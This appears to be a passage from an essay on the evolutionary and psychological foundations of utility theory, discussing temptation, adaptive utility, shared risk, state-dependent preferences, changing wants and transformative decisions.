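The same model can produce preferences that look foolish. People easily leave cashews in the pantry but struggle to ignore a bowl on the coffee table. According to Samuelson and Swinkels, people would most like to have no cashews in front of them, but if the cashews are there, they would rather eat them than resist them. Similarly, a diner might prefer a salad on its own to a steak, but prefer the steak to eating the salad with the steak in front of them. A single utility number for the salad cannot represent both preferences, because it would have to be both higher and lower than the steak's.

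The example of a hunter shows how this could help someone reproduce. She has to decide whether to go hunting and whether to eat meat that is already in front of her. She can judge the hunt fairly well because she can see where the game has gone and how dangerous the ground is. She is a poor judge of whether she needs the meal, because she can learn little from years of plenty about the chance of famine next year. She would do best to rely on her own judgment about hunting, and to eat available meat unless she has a very strong reason to refuse.

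A high utility for meat would send her on hunts that are too dangerous, while a low one would make her pass up meals she needs. She does better with a moderate liking for meat and a dislike of leaving it uneaten when it is in sight. The dislike pushes her to eat but doesn't affect her decision to hunt, because no meat is in sight yet. Samuelson and Swinkels stress that this dislike would have been useful in the environment where it evolved, so it isn't just an old instinct misfiring today. However, they rely on everyday examples and have no direct evidence of what ancestral hunters misjudged.

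A theorist can restore a single utility function by treating "salad alone" and "salad beside a steak" as different outcomes, as with lemonade in hot and cold weather. This is less arbitrary than inventing a taste for losing, because the model gives a reason for including that detail. It also implies that hiding the steak will make the salad more enjoyable, which can be tested.

### Utility that adapts to its surroundings

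Other models start from the limits of perception. Robson and Robalino compare utility to a voltmeter. On a range of 1,000 volts, the needle barely moves for 3 volts or 4, and on a range of 2 volts it sticks at the top for both. To tell 3 volts from 4, an engineer has to choose a range that suits the voltages she expects.

Suppose a creature must choose the larger of two random amounts of food, but can tell only whether each is above or below a threshold. If both are on the same side, it has to guess. The best threshold is the median, which leaves both amounts on the same side half the time, so the creature picks the smaller amount a quarter of the time. With N thresholds, it makes the fewest mistakes if a new amount is equally likely to fall into each of the N + 1 intervals they create. Its chance of a mistake is then 1/(2(N + 1)), or 5% with nine thresholds.

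If an amount's utility is the share of thresholds below it, that utility roughly equals the amount's percentile rank among the amounts the creature usually finds. The function is steep where amounts are common and flat where they are rare. In 2009 the economist Nick Netzer worked out the best thresholds when mistakes are weighted by how much food the creature loses. Confusing two nearly equal amounts then matters little, so the best thresholds are less tightly bunched. Where amounts are eight times as common, thresholds should be only four times as dense.

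When the environment changes, the thresholds need to move. In one rule that Robson and Robalino describe, each new amount moves the thresholds on either side a small step towards it. They simulated this rule for 100,000 rounds and made large amounts much more common after round 20,000. Average utility rose sharply and then fell back to its original level, although the creature kept finding more food. Psychologists call a similar pattern in reports of happiness the "hedonic treadmill".

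The creature always ranks more food above less, but the gaps between its utilities, which determine how it values gambles, change over time. In the simulation, the utility of an amount halfway up the scale falls from about 0.5 to about 0.03. If the creature used these numbers to choose between gambles, it would at first trade that amount only for at least an even chance of the maximum, but later it would accept a 4% chance. Its preferences could satisfy all four axioms at each time, but no fixed function of food would represent its preferences at both times.

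There is some evidence that brains encode utility. Robson and Robalino report an experiment in which Stauffer, Lak and Schultz estimated two monkeys' utilities from their choices between gambles for juice. When the monkeys later received unexpected juice, the firing rates of their dopamine neurons were similar to the estimated utilities. This supports a mentalist reading of utility, at least for juice. But the match does not show that the firing causes the choices. Neuroscientists also still disagree about whether dopamine mainly helps animals learn about rewards or makes them want rewards.

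### Moving to California

Adaptation can also make people misjudge how satisfied they will be. The psychologists David Schkade and Daniel Kahneman found that students in Michigan and Los Angeles were about equally satisfied with their lives, though those in Michigan expected people in Los Angeles to be more satisfied. Psychologists call the utility that guides a choice *decision utility* and the satisfaction that follows *experienced utility*. If the two differ, someone who moves to California for the weather may be making a mistake.

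*The evolution of decision and experienced utilities* (Robson and Samuelson, 2011) argues that the move may be right even though the expectation is wrong. The paper assumes that the brain limits satisfaction to a range between a minimum and a maximum, and that people cannot reliably distinguish two utilities that are very close. Under these limits, the best utility function has a cutoff, with full satisfaction above it and none below. A person still has a reason to choose carefully, because a better decision raises her chance of getting above the cutoff.

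For example, suppose a woman expects a good move to add 10 units to her fitness, and good decisions after the move to add another 10. While she is deciding where to live, her cutoff is 20. Her new job turns out better than she expected, so the move is worth 14. Her cutoff then rises to 24, so that her remaining decisions can still affect whether she reaches it. She makes good decisions after the move, but the weather is slightly worse than usual and her total is 23. Before the move she would have counted 23 as a success, but now it leaves her dissatisfied.

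In the model, she chooses the better place because she wrongly expects to be happier there, not foreseeing that her cutoff will move. If she did foresee it, she would have no reason to prefer one place to another, since her chance of ending up satisfied would be one half wherever she went.

As errors of perception become very small, the woman's decisions before and after the move both approach those that maximise total fitness. One unchanging function therefore describes everything she does on the as-if reading, whereas on the mentalist reading she has two utility functions, and the first leads her to misjudge the second.

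This defence judges her choice by its effect on her fitness, which she may not care about. If she wants a satisfying life, it is little comfort to learn that people with her illusions have tended to leave more children. According to the publisher's description, *The Evolutionary Foundations of Preferences* (Robson and Samuelson, 2026) will discuss the difficulties that such findings raise for welfare economics. Cambridge University Press scheduled the book for about 30 September 2026.

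### Own risk and shared risk

The argument that selection favours expected utility depends on what kind of risk people face. Suppose a person has no offspring with no meals, 1.5 on average with one meal and 2 with two. One meal for certain is then better than a coin toss between two meals and none, which yields one offspring on average. If everyone tosses her own coin, the growth of a large population depends on the average number of offspring per person, so the type that maximises expected offspring takes over. The utility of each amount of food is the expected number of offspring it supports.

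Suppose each person reproduces alone, lives for one generation, and chooses between a gamble and a safe option. The gamble gives three offspring or one, with equal chances, and the safe option gives 1.9. The gamblers' fortunes may all depend on the same coin, or each gambler may toss a separate one. If they toss separate coins, about half of them win in every generation, so their numbers roughly double each time and they outgrow the people who choose the safe option.

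If all the gamblers share a single toss, they triple in a good generation and only replace themselves in a bad one. Over one good and one bad generation, their numbers multiply by 3 × 1 = 3, whereas separate tosses would give 2 × 2 = 4. With the shared toss, their long-run growth factor is √3, about 1.73 per generation, which is less than 1.9.

| | Long-run growth per generation | Descendants per founder after ten generations |
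|---|---|---|
| Safe option | 1.9 | 613 |
| Gamble, separate tosses | 2 | 1,024 |
| Gamble, one shared toss | 1.73 | 243 (five good and five bad generations) |

Across all possible runs of luck, the shared gamble still gives an average of 1,024 descendants after ten generations, but this average depends heavily on a few very lucky runs. A run of ten good generations has a one in 1,024 chance and would give 59,049 descendants. After 100 generations, the gamblers would be ahead of the safe type in fewer than 5% of possible runs.

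A gambler has an even chance of three offspring or one whether the tosses are separate or shared. Any utility function that depends only on her own offspring must therefore give the gamble the same value in both cases, so it can't rank the gamble above a guaranteed 1.9 offspring when the tosses are separate and below it when they are shared. How good the gamble is for her also depends on what happens to everyone else. Robson and Robalino, who describe this effect using a model Robson published in 1996, conclude that selection can favour preferences that aren't purely selfish.

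### Counting offspring relative to the population

One repair is to divide a person's offspring by the average number in the rest of the population. The biologist Alan Grafen proposed such a measure in 1999, and Okasha has examined what it means for the theory of rational choice. Robson and Robalino attribute the economic version to Curry, who showed in 2001 that the most successful type maximises the expected value of this ratio.

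Suppose everyone else gambles, and we divide each person's number of children by the population average. With separate tosses, that average is always two. A gambler gets 3/2 or 1/2, which averages 1, while someone who plays safe gets 1.9/2, or 0.95, so the gamble is better. With a shared toss, a gambler gets 3/3 or 1/1, which is always 1. Someone who plays safe gets 1.9/3 in a good generation and 1.9/1 in a bad one, averaging about 1.27. The safe option is now better, because its 1.9 children are furthest above the average when other people have few.

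The best choice can also depend on what others do. If everyone else plays safe, the population averages 1.9 however the coin lands, and a lone gambler can expect 2/1.9, or about 1.05, relative to that average. So she should gamble, even when all gamblers share the same toss. If every member of a type reasons this way, about 19% of them end up gambling. The type then grows by a factor of about 2.11 in good generations and 1.73 in bad ones, or about 1.91 per generation in the long run, which is slightly better than the 1.9 it would get if all of them played safe.

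The repair keeps the axioms by describing the outcomes in more detail. "Three offspring when others average three" and "three offspring when others average two" become different outcomes, with utilities of 1 and 1.5. Someone who maximises expected utility over these outcomes has a fixed utility function, but it depends on how many offspring others have as well as how many she has.

The effect of shared risk also depends on how a population reproduces. Robson and Robalino describe a model by Robatto and Szentes in which people can give birth at any moment, and birth and death rates do not depend on age. In that model, a shared risk to the growth rate does no more harm than separate risks. Robson and Samuelson later showed that shared risk usually does more harm again once fertility or mortality depends on age. Humans take many years to reach reproductive age, so the model with distinct generations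 may describe them better.

### A laser and a stack of boxes

In 2024, Oprea and Robalino tested whether people are more cautious when they share a risk. As Robson and Robalino report, each participant chose how many boxes to stack, from 0 to 50. A laser then fired at a random height. Participants earned money for every box if the laser missed their stack, and nothing if it hit. Someone indifferent to risk would stack 25. When participants faced the laser alone, they stacked 19.5 on average.

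In one version, the participant's choice also set the stacks of 30 other people, and the same laser decided everyone's payment. Participants were more cautious, even though each choice gave them the same personal chances as before. The shift was small, about the size of the difference in risk aversion found between men and women. Participants were also more cautious in a second version, where they chose only for themselves but still faced the same laser as the other 30, so a dislike of taking risks on behalf of others may not fully explain the shift.

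In a third version, the participant's stack hung from the ceiling, so she tended to win when the others lost. The extra caution disappeared, and participants took slightly more risk than when they were alone, though the increase was not statistically significant.

These results count against the view that people care only about their own chances of a payment. They are weaker evidence about evolution, because participants playing for money in small groups might have made the same choices if they had learned from their classmates to enjoy coming out ahead.

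They do help to answer Hodgson's charge that a utility function can be made to fit any behaviour. Fitting functions to evolved behaviour after the event would be as trivial as he thinks, but the theory of shared risk predicted a difference that ordinary expected utility, applied to a person's own earnings, rules out, and the experiment could have failed to find it. The test is slightly weaker than it looks, because different assumptions about births and deaths can also lead to indifference to shared risk or even a liking for it. However, demographers can check many of those assumptions without looking at anyone's choices.

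### Modules in place of a utility function

Vromen, in *Why the Economic Conception of Human Behaviour Might Lack a Biological Basis*, doubts that selection produced utility maximisers. He notes that Robson once called biological evolution the best hope for justifying economists' usual view that preferences never change. Vromen's main objection is that Robson compares only two kinds of creature: automata with fixed responses and flexible choosers with a utility function. Nobody has shown that our ancestors competed with such automata, and at least one other kind of creature is possible.

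Evolutionary psychologists such as Leda Cosmides and John Tooby think the mind contains many specialised mechanisms, or modules, for particular kinds of problem. In their best-known example, people often misapply a rule of logic, but do much better when the same task is about catching someone who has cheated on a social agreement. Cosmides and Tooby take this as evidence of a module for detecting cheats. Gerd Gigerenzer and his colleagues have a similar view of simple rules of thumb, which use little information but work well in the right surroundings.

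A creature with many such mechanisms can be flexible, because different circumstances switch on different ones. Vromen adds that the mechanisms can produce new desires as well as new beliefs. In that case desires are not the fixed inputs to a decision that they are in Robson's early models. Specialised mechanisms may also be faster and make fewer mistakes than careful deliberation, at least for recurring problems.

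Vromen also questions the claim that a utility function is compact. The claim assumes that a creature without one would need a separate instruction for every pair of meals, and he sees no reason why inborn responses should work that way. It also leaves out the effort of comparing utilities each time the creature makes a choice.

Another objection concerns memory. In one of Robson's models, a creature learns which of two options is better by keeping a running total of how much more utility one has given it than the other. Vromen points out that this takes a lot of memory. A creature that remembered only its latest experience could have the same utility function and still switch between the options forever. He concludes that Robson has shown the advantage of intelligence but has assumed the utility function.

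This seems right about the learning model, but it doesn't undermine the case for tastes. In the example with one or two offspring, a creature with an inborn taste for the better way of life needs hardly any memory and still outbreeds one that experiments. The disagreement about modules is partly about how stable our ancestors' conditions were. Specialised rules would have served them well if they mostly faced the same problems for thousands of generations, but if conditions kept changing, general tastes and the ability to work out how to satisfy them would have been more useful. Vromen concedes that Robson's conclusions may turn out to be true.

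Modules also have to work together. A hungry animal may smell food and a predator in the same place, and it can't both approach and run away. Robson and Robalino cite research suggesting that pleasures as different as food and music involve similar brain circuits, which might let an animal compare unlike things on one scale. Always putting flight before feeding would be simpler, but an animal that accepted no risk for any meal could starve where predators are never far away. Many animals do feed near predators, and they often take greater risks when hungrier.

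## Wants that change with the body and over a life

An animal may take greater risks for food when it is hungry because the same meal is then worth more to it. People's wants change in this way several times a day, and over decades people may come to want a different kind of life. Neither change necessarily violates the axioms of rational choice, but both make it hard to find one utility function that describes a person throughout life.

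### Putting hunger into the outcome

The standard reply is to treat hunger as the theorist treated the weather in the lemonade and cocoa case. Soup gets one number for a hungry diner and another for a full one. Both numbers stay the same all day, but which one applies changes as the diner eats.

*State-Dependent Decisions Cause Apparent Violations of Rationality in Animal Choice* (Schuck-Paim, Pompilio and Kacelnik, 2004) gives the example of a diner who prefers lamb to ice cream before dinner, ice cream to coffee just after it, and coffee to lamb a few minutes later. Taken together, her preferences form a cycle, but nobody would call her irrational, because her condition is different each time.

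This reply is open to Hodgson's charge if the theorist can invent a new bodily condition for every awkward choice. It says more if he specifies in advance how the body's condition affects the worth of a meal. Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, do this by starting from set points, the levels of glucose, water, temperature and so on that a body needs to maintain. If hᵢ is the current level of one of these and hᵢ* is its set point, the animal's drive is

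D(H) = (|h₁* − h₁|ⁿ + |h₂* − h₂|ⁿ + …)^(1/m)

where H stands for all the current levels together. Drive is therefore a measure of how far the body is from where it should be, and the constants n and m determine how steeply it grows. An outcome that changes the levels by K has a reward equal to the drive it removes:

r = D(H) − D(H + K)

Suppose n is 4, m is 2, and food is the animal's only need. If the animal is 6 units short of food, its drive is the square root of 6⁴, or 36. A meal of 2 units leaves it 4 units short, with a drive of 16, so the reward is 20. The same meal is worth much less to an animal that has recently eaten, and it harms one that is already full.

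| Units short of food | Drive before the meal | Drive after a meal of 2 units | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 36 | 16 | 20 |
| 3 | 9 | 1 | 8 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 (1 unit too many) | 0 |
| 0 | 0 | 4 (2 units too many) | −4 |

One need can also reduce the reward from meeting another. If the animal in the top row is 6 units short of water as well, the meal's reward falls from 20 to about 11.5. Keramati and Gutkin cite experiments in which calcium deprivation reduces the appetite for phosphorus and hunger inhibits sexual behaviour. The animal is also cautious about gambles. Two units of food for certain are worth 20, while a coin toss between 4 units and nothing is worth only 16, because the first units relieve more hunger than later ones.

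Yet the function that gives each bodily state its value, −D(H), never changes, unlike the utility that may have evolved to adapt to its surroundings. The reward of a meal is the difference in value between the animal's bodily states before and after eating, and it varies only because the animal starts from a different state each time.

The model also gives animals a reason to value later rewards less than immediate ones. An animal that is 6 units short of food can eat its fill at once, for a reward of 36. It could instead let its shortage grow to 9 units, for a penalty of 45, and then eat its fill for a reward of 81. Both courses add up to 36, so an animal that valued all rewards equally, whenever they came, would have no reason to avoid the second, however dangerous it was. If the animal discounts the later reward by 10%, the second course is worth only 27.9, and eating at once is better.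 Keramati and Gutkin prove that, with this kind of discounting, the behaviour that collects the most reward also keeps the body closest to its set points.

Animals judge a meal before they have digested it, so the model has them estimate its value from taste and smell. This fits an experiment in which thirsty animals learned to peck a key that delivered water to the mouth, but not one that delivered the same amount straight to the stomach. It might also explain the appeal of saccharin, which tastes like food but supplies no energy. With saccharin, the animal's choices follow its estimate rather than its actual need.

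Most of the support for the model comes from simulations of findings that were already known, and Keramati and Gutkin chose the parameters n and m so that the model would reproduce several of them. The simulations are therefore weak evidence that brains calculate drives in this way. The model does show that constantly shifting wants are compatible with a fixed function, but only for needs that have a set point, and it is hard to say what the set point would be for friendship or a career.

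### The starlings and the decoy

Schuck-Paim and colleagues used European starlings to test whether hunger can explain apparent inconsistencies in animals' choices. The birds chose between a larger amount of food after a longer wait and a smaller amount after a shorter one. Both options gave half a unit of food per second of waiting. Some trials added a third option, a decoy that gave only a quarter of a unit per second.

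A decoy that is worse than both main options should not affect a consistent chooser's preference between them. Earlier studies found that decoys did affect animals' preferences, and researchers took this as a sign that animals, like people, judge an option by comparing it with the others available. But decoys also provide food, so a starling that trains with a large, slow decoy eats more over a session than one that trains with a small, quick decoy.

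The researchers first imitated this difference without decoys by giving the birds extra food. The birds preferred the larger, slower option more strongly when they had eaten less. The researchers then added the decoys. Among six birds whose total food they left uncorrected, the preference shifted in the same direction, though the shift was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.06). Among another six, they made up the difference with extra food and found no shift.

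When the researchers compared trials with and without a third option, the decoy, in the same kind of session, so that the birds were equally well fed, they found that it had no effect on the uncorrected birds' choices. Some of these birds' choices looked inconsistent when the researchers compared sessions with different decoys, because a decoy seemed to make the birds choose the smaller, quicker option more often, which no fixed ranking allows.

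Each group had only six birds, so not finding a shift is weak evidence that none exists. The effect of food alone was much clearer, and it was enough to produce the kind of change others had attributed to irrationality. Schuck-Paim and colleagues suggest this effect may also explain an earlier result with grey jays. The jays that seemed to take irrational risks for three raisins had collected about 25 raisins beforehand, while the more cautious group had collected about 62. They don't claim the effect explains every inconsistency in animals.

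They also warn that it is hard to predict how hunger will affect a choice. Their own birds became more willing to wait for a large reward when short of food, whereas hungry animals in some other studies became less patient. Because hunger could be used to explain away a shift in either direction, the explanation needs a test like the one done with the starlings.

### The husband's bet

An experimenter can change a starling's hunger while keeping its options the same. A person's grief is harder to separate from an outcome. In a letter to Leonard Savage dated 8 January 1971 and published in 1987, Robert Aumann described a man who would rather bet on his wife's survival than on a coin toss.

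Suppose he gives her an even chance of surviving her operation, and each dollar would be worth a quarter as much to him if she died. A bet that pays $100 if she survives is worth ½ × 100 = 50 to him. A bet that pays $100 if a coin lands heads is worth ½ × (½ × 100 + ½ × 25) = 31.25. He bets on her survival because he might win the coin bet after she has died, when the money is worth less to him.

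An observer might try to measure how likely the husband thinks his wife is to survive by finding a lottery he values as much as this bet. A chance q of winning $100, whatever happens in the operation, is worth 62.5q to him, so he is indifferent between the lottery and the bet when q is 0.8. The observer concludes that he gives his wife an 80% chance of surviving, when he gives her 50%.

We can't tell from the husband's choices that Savage's assumption of constant worth has failed. He obeys all of Savage's axioms, and he chooses just as a man would who cared equally about money in both cases but was more hopeful about the operation.

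In other versions his choices break an axiom. Baccelli (2015), in *Do bets reveal beliefs?*, considers a husband who would become more cautious after his wife's death, so that x dollars are worth x to him if she lives and √x if she dies. He can choose between two bets with the same prize. The first pays if she dies, which he thinks has a chance of ½. The second pays if she lives and his ticket wins a lottery with five equally likely tickets, which has a chance of 1/10. If the prize is $100, the first bet is worth ½ × 10 = 5 to him and the second is worth 1/10 × 100 = 10, so he chooses the second. If the prize is $9, the first is worth 1.5 and the second 0.9, so he chooses the first. He therefore seems to think that her living and the ticket winning is more likely than her death when the prize is large, and less likely when it is small.

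One of Savage's axioms requires that the size of the prize not affect which event a person prefers to bet on. The cautious husband violates it, although his beliefs are definite. Baccelli argues that this is not irrational, because the axiom serves to let an observer measure beliefs through bets, and people have no duty to make their beliefs easy to measure. Baccelli also imagines a husband who, if his wife died, would give up worldly things and regard money as a burden. That man would rather bet on something impossible than on her death, because the impossible bet could never pay out.

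Savage answered Aumann later the same month. He thought that a theorist should describe outcomes so that their worth stays the same, and he admitted that this could sound grotesque. It would allow him to say, for example, that he would not mind being hanged as long as it did no damage to his health or reputation. The husband's outcome would then be something like "$100 and bereaved" instead of "$100".

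This creates a problem because Savage's theory also requires a person to rank every possible assignment of outcomes to states. The husband would have to rank an act that leaves him $100 richer and bereaved even if his wife survives. *Subjectively Expected State-Independent Utility on State-Dependent Consequence Domains* (1997) makes the same objection about death and serious injury, arguing that it makes no sense to assume that the same outcomes are available in every state.

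### The price of state-dependent utility

The alternative is to drop Savage's assumption and give each outcome a separate utility in each state. The worth of an act f is then

U(f) = Σ u(f(s), s) · P(s)

where P(s) is the person's probability for state s, and u(f(s), s) is what the act's outcome is worth to her in that state. Economists who study insurance use such functions routinely, because the worth of money can depend on whether a person is healthy, disabled or dead. The function is fixed, and it handles hunger and grief equally well.

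The drawback, as with the two people who disagreed about rain, is that choices no longer reveal beliefs. Suppose three men's wives face the same operation. Adam is the man in Aumann's case. Ben is more hopeful that his wife will survive, and would value money just as much if she died. Carl expects his wife to die, and would then hardly care about money.

| | Chance she lives | Chance she dies | Worth of $100 if she lives | Worth of $100 if she dies | Chance × worth if she lives | Chance × worth if she dies |
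|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adam | 50% | 50% | 100 | 25 | 50 | 12.5 |
| Ben | 80% | 20% | 100 | 100 | 80 | 20 |
| Carl | 20% | 80% | 100 | 6.25 | 20 | 5 |

Only the last two columns matter for choice, and for each man the first is four times the second, so all three will accept and refuse the same bets. Karni and colleagues set out the general rule that a theorist can multiply the probability of each state by any positive number without changing the choices, provided he divides every utility in that state by the same number and then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. To get Ben's numbers from Adam's, he multiplies the probability of death by a quarter and the worth of money after death by four.

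This matters mainly under the mentalist reading, which holds that Adam, Ben and Carl differ in what they believe and in how much they love their wives. We could not distinguish the three men by any bet on the operation.

One way to separate a person's beliefs from what money is worth to him in each state is to ask him about imagined lotteries. Karni and Schmeidler (1980), in *An Expected Utility Theory for State-Dependent Preferences*, add a second set of preferences, over imagined lotteries with stated probabilities. Suppose we tell each husband to imagine that his wife has an even chance of living. A prize of $100 if she lives would then be worth as much to Adam as $400 if she dies. Ben would need only $100 if she dies, and Carl would need $1,600. We can learn from these answers what money is worth to each man in each state, and then work out his real beliefs from his real bets. The two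 sets of preferences have to agree about which prizes are better within each state, which Karni and Schmeidler assume as an axiom.

The imagined choices can be odd. In one example, a football fan has to compare watching a match in the stadium in the rain with watching it at home in sunshine, though nobody can offer him a choice of weather. Sometimes ordinary behaviour provides part of the answer. A traveller who cancels a flight in bad weather and goes by land changes her own chances of survival, which reveals something about how she ranks different odds. But Baccelli argues that any complete solution has to rely on preferences that go beyond choices. This is a serious concession for economists who hoped to avoid questions about the mind.

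### Wanting things in another state

The method also requires people to know how much they would value things in a condition they are not in. Adam has to say how much he would care about money after a death that hasn't happened. There is good evidence that people make systematic mistakes in much easier cases, such as predicting how hungry they will be in the afternoon.

In *Out of Control*, Loewenstein (1996) calls hunger, thirst, sexual desire, pain, cravings, moods and emotions "visceral factors". He shows how to include them in a utility function by adding a variable for each factor at each time, but he thinks that treating them as another kind of taste hides important differences. A person is obviously better off without pain, whatever else she has, but whether she would be better off with different tastes is a philosophical puzzle. Visceral factors also come and go quickly, without permanently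 changing how a person is disposed to act.

He adds that their influence grows out of proportion as they get stronger. A slightly tired person may sensibly leave work early, but a very tired one may fall asleep at the wheel, which nobody decides to do. When that happens, there may be no choice for a utility function to represent.

His other main claim is that people underestimate these factors when they are not feeling them. In a 1984 study, most of a group of pregnant women said they preferred to give birth without anaesthesia, and most of them reversed their decision once labour began. None changed their minds in the days before labour, as some should have if, as an economist might say, they simply gave more weight to pain as it came nearer. Women who had given birth before also reversed their decisions, so inexperience can't be the whole explanation.

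It is not obvious which decision was the mistake. The women may have underestimated the pain beforehand, or judged it correctly and then found that they couldn't bear it. Someone could regard the earlier decision as considered and the later one as a surrender, or think that a woman in labour is the best judge of how much avoiding the pain is worth. Loewenstein compares what people do with what they think is in their interest, but this doesn't settle which decision was mistaken if their view of their interest changes with the pain.

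Strong desire sometimes seems to change what people want without changing what they believe. *The Role of Emotion in Economic Behavior* (Rick and Loewenstein, 2008) describes an experiment in which men answered questions either in their normal state or while sexually aroused. The aroused men were less likely to say they would use a condom, but just as likely to agree that withdrawal can still lead to pregnancy. The men were answering about imagined situations, so the experiment doesn't show what they would have done.

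### A snack next week

In *Predicting Hunger*, Read and van Leeuwen (1998) separated mistaken predictions from changes of mind. They offered free snacks to 200 employees of banks, shops and other workplaces in Amsterdam. Each person chose a snack to receive a week later, either fruit or something less healthy, such as crisps or a chocolate bar. Some chose just after lunch and others late in the afternoon, when most would be hungry. They all knew at which of these times the snack would come.

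If utility depends only on the snack and on how hungry a person is when she eats it, her hunger on the day she chooses should not affect her choice, and the two rows of the table below should be the same. The table shows the percentage of people who chose an unhealthy snack.

| | Snack to arrive when hungry | Snack to arrive when full |
|---|---|---|
| Chose while hungry | 78% | 44% |
| Chose while full | 56% | 26% |

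People allowed for their future hunger, which raised the share of unhealthy choices by 30 to 34 percentage points. But their hunger at the time of choosing, which was irrelevant to a snack they would eat a week later, also raised that share by about 20 points.

A defender of fixed utility can argue that the hungry clerk has a stable utility function over snacks and bodily states, and merely misjudges how much she will want a chocolate bar after lunch next Tuesday. This keeps the function fixed but makes advance choices a poor guide to it, and an observer has to rely on those choices to learn what a person prefers in states she isn't in.

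When the researchers came back a week later, they let everyone choose again. Depending on the group, between 62% and 82% of those who had picked fruit switched to something unhealthy, while at most 8% of the others switched to fruit. Misprediction can't easily explain this. People who were hungry when they first chose, and were choosing for a time when they would be hungry again, could go by how they felt, yet most of those who had picked fruit still switched.

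Read and van Leeuwen explain the switch by saying that people give extra weight to whatever is immediate. In their example, a healthy option gives 25 units of utility at first and 200 later, and an unhealthy one gives 100 at both times. Suppose that people count anything delayed at half its value. If they can have the snack now, the healthy option is worth 25 + 100 = 125 and the unhealthy one 100 + 50 = 150. A week in advance, all the utility is delayed, so the healthy option is worth 112.5 and the unhealthy one 100.

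One Tuesday she prefers fruit to chocolate for the following Tuesday. When that day comes, she prefers the chocolate, though she is just as hungry as before and has the same information. No single function of the outcomes represents both rankings, as with the woman who changes her mind about where to grow old.

The snack was free, so little was at stake, and the researchers inferred people's hunger from the time of day instead of measuring it. The experiment is still useful because it shows two problems that need different solutions. Better self-knowledge would help people who mispredict what they will want, but someone who knows she will want the chocolate still has to decide whether to follow her present preference or her later one.

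### Decisions that change the person

After hunger passes, a person can usually judge whether she chose well while hungry. But some decisions change the standards by which she would judge them. In a 2006 essay, the philosopher Edna Ullmann-Margalit called these "big decisions". Her examples included marriage, emigration and leaving a career. Such a decision is hard to undo and changes the person's core beliefs and desires. She makes it knowing this, and the option she rejected continues to matter to her afterwards.

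Ullmann-Margalit told of a man who hesitated to have children because his friends had become boring when they did. Eventually he had a child, became boring in the same way, and was happy. He had predicted the change correctly, and the result was bad by his old standards but good by his new ones. She concluded that the usual account of rational choice cannot guide such a decision, because it starts from a person's preferences and the decision replaces them. She also suspected that people often avoid facing such decisions by drifting into a new life in small steps.

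In *Transformative Experience* (2014), L. A. Paul imagines an offer to become a vampire. Friends who have accepted say that it is wonderful, but that nobody can understand it beforehand. Paul thinks that having a first child is similar. If a person can't know what an experience is like until she has it, she can't assign it a utility by imagining it, and so she can't compare its expected utility with that of staying as she is. Paul suggests that the person might instead decide whether she wants to discover the new life for its own sake, whatever it turns out to be like.

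Critics, including the philosopher Richard Pettigrew, reply that a person can be uncertain about her own utilities just as she can be about the weather. Suppose that, after talking to many parents who resemble her, a woman thinks there is a 60% chance that parenthood would be worth 10 to her and a 40% chance that it would be worth −5. The expected utility of parenthood is then 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 5 = 4. If staying childless is worth 3, she should have the child. She can calculate this without knowing what parenthood is like, just as a patient can weigh a drug's side effects without having felt them.

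Paul objects that someone who decides in this way is replacing her own point of view with statistics about strangers. This seems a weak reason to ignore good evidence. But the critics' method does not help Ullmann-Margalit's reluctant father, who did not lack information. If parenthood is worth 10 by the standards he will have and −5 by the standards he has now, it would be a mistake to average the two numbers as if he were unsure which was correct.

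### Tastes as stable as the Rocky Mountains

In 1977, George Stigler and Gary Becker proposed that economists treat tastes as stable over time and much the same for everybody. They argued that what looks like a new taste is actually a change in a person's skills or experience, or in the prices they face.

Their best-known example is music. Stigler and Becker argue that people want records and concert tickets only as a means of producing something more basic, which they call music appreciation. The appreciation a listener gets from an hour of music depends on her "music capital", the knowledge and habits she has built up from past listening. Her utility is u(M, Z), where M is music appreciation, which depends on her listening time and music capital, and Z is everything else she enjoys.

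Suppose an hour of opera gives a beginner 1 unit of appreciation and a seasoned listener 3, while an hour at the cinema gives either of them 2 units of Z. Each unit of appreciation is worth as much as a unit of Z. The beginner therefore goes to the cinema, but once she is a seasoned listener she goes to the opera. Her utility function u is the same even though her taste seems to have changed, because she has only become better at getting something she always wanted.

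The proposal has some content. It implies, for example, that people should put more effort into learning to enjoy opera when they are young, because they will have longer to enjoy it. It also keeps economists from explaining every surprise by saying that tastes have changed. However, nobody can measure music appreciation directly, so theorists may be tempted to invent a new kind of capital whenever they need one, which is close to Hodgson's complaint.

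The more serious objection to the theory is that it misdescribes a change of values. In the music example, the beginner could accept that a trained ear would give her more of what she already wanted. The reluctant father could not have accepted that having a child would do the same for him. He knew he would probably be content with a child, but he didn't want to become a man who would be content with that life. To fit him into the theory, we would have to say that he always wanted contentment in general and became more efficient at getting it from evenings at home. This might predict what he did, but it leaves out his reason for hesitating.

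### A vote among one's selves

In *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2019), Pettigrew accepts that values change and tries to explain how a person should decide anyway. He treats her past, present and future selves somewhat like members of a committee, each with its own utility function. He argues that she should maximise the expected value of a weighted average of these functions.

Suppose the woman who favours the city at twenty and the country at sixty has to choose a home for her retirement many years in advance. Her younger self gives the city a utility of 10 and the country 4, while her older self gives them 2 and 6. With equal weights, the city averages 6 and the country 5, so she should choose the city. If her older self has twice the weight, because she is the one who will live there, the city averages 4.67 and the country 5.33, so she should choose the country.

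This does give her a single function to act on, and it lets her take the later self's wants seriously without always deferring to them. But the result depends heavily on the weights. It is natural to give less weight to a self with whom she has little in common, but a religious convert may feel that her earlier self deserves none. And if future selves count, she has to decide whether to include one that would exist only because of the choice she is making, such as a cult member trained to be glad she joined.

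The strongest objection is that the recommendation depends on the unit of each utility function, which is arbitrary and not determined by her preferences at either age. The older self's utilities could as well be 4 and 12 as 2 and 6. With equal weights, the city would then average 7 and the country 8, so she should move to the country instead.

Economists face the same problem when they try to add up different people's utilities, and Pettigrew recognises that he has to deal with it. Comparisons within a single life may be easier. If the woman has dreaded blindness equally at twenty and at sixty, the gap between seeing and being blind could serve as a common unit for her utility functions at the two ages. But she would have to judge for herself that her dread was the same, because her choices at each age only show how blindness compares with the other things she cares about at that age. The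 more her outlook changes, the fewer such fixed points she has and the more she needs the method.

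## Fear of death and values people will not trade

Most people want to stay alive at every age, even if their other preferences change. Many also say that they would not risk their lives for any amount of money. Someone who meant this literally would violate the continuity axiom, so no von Neumann-Morgenstern utility function could represent her preferences, however stable they were.

### A hundred dollars and a small risk of death

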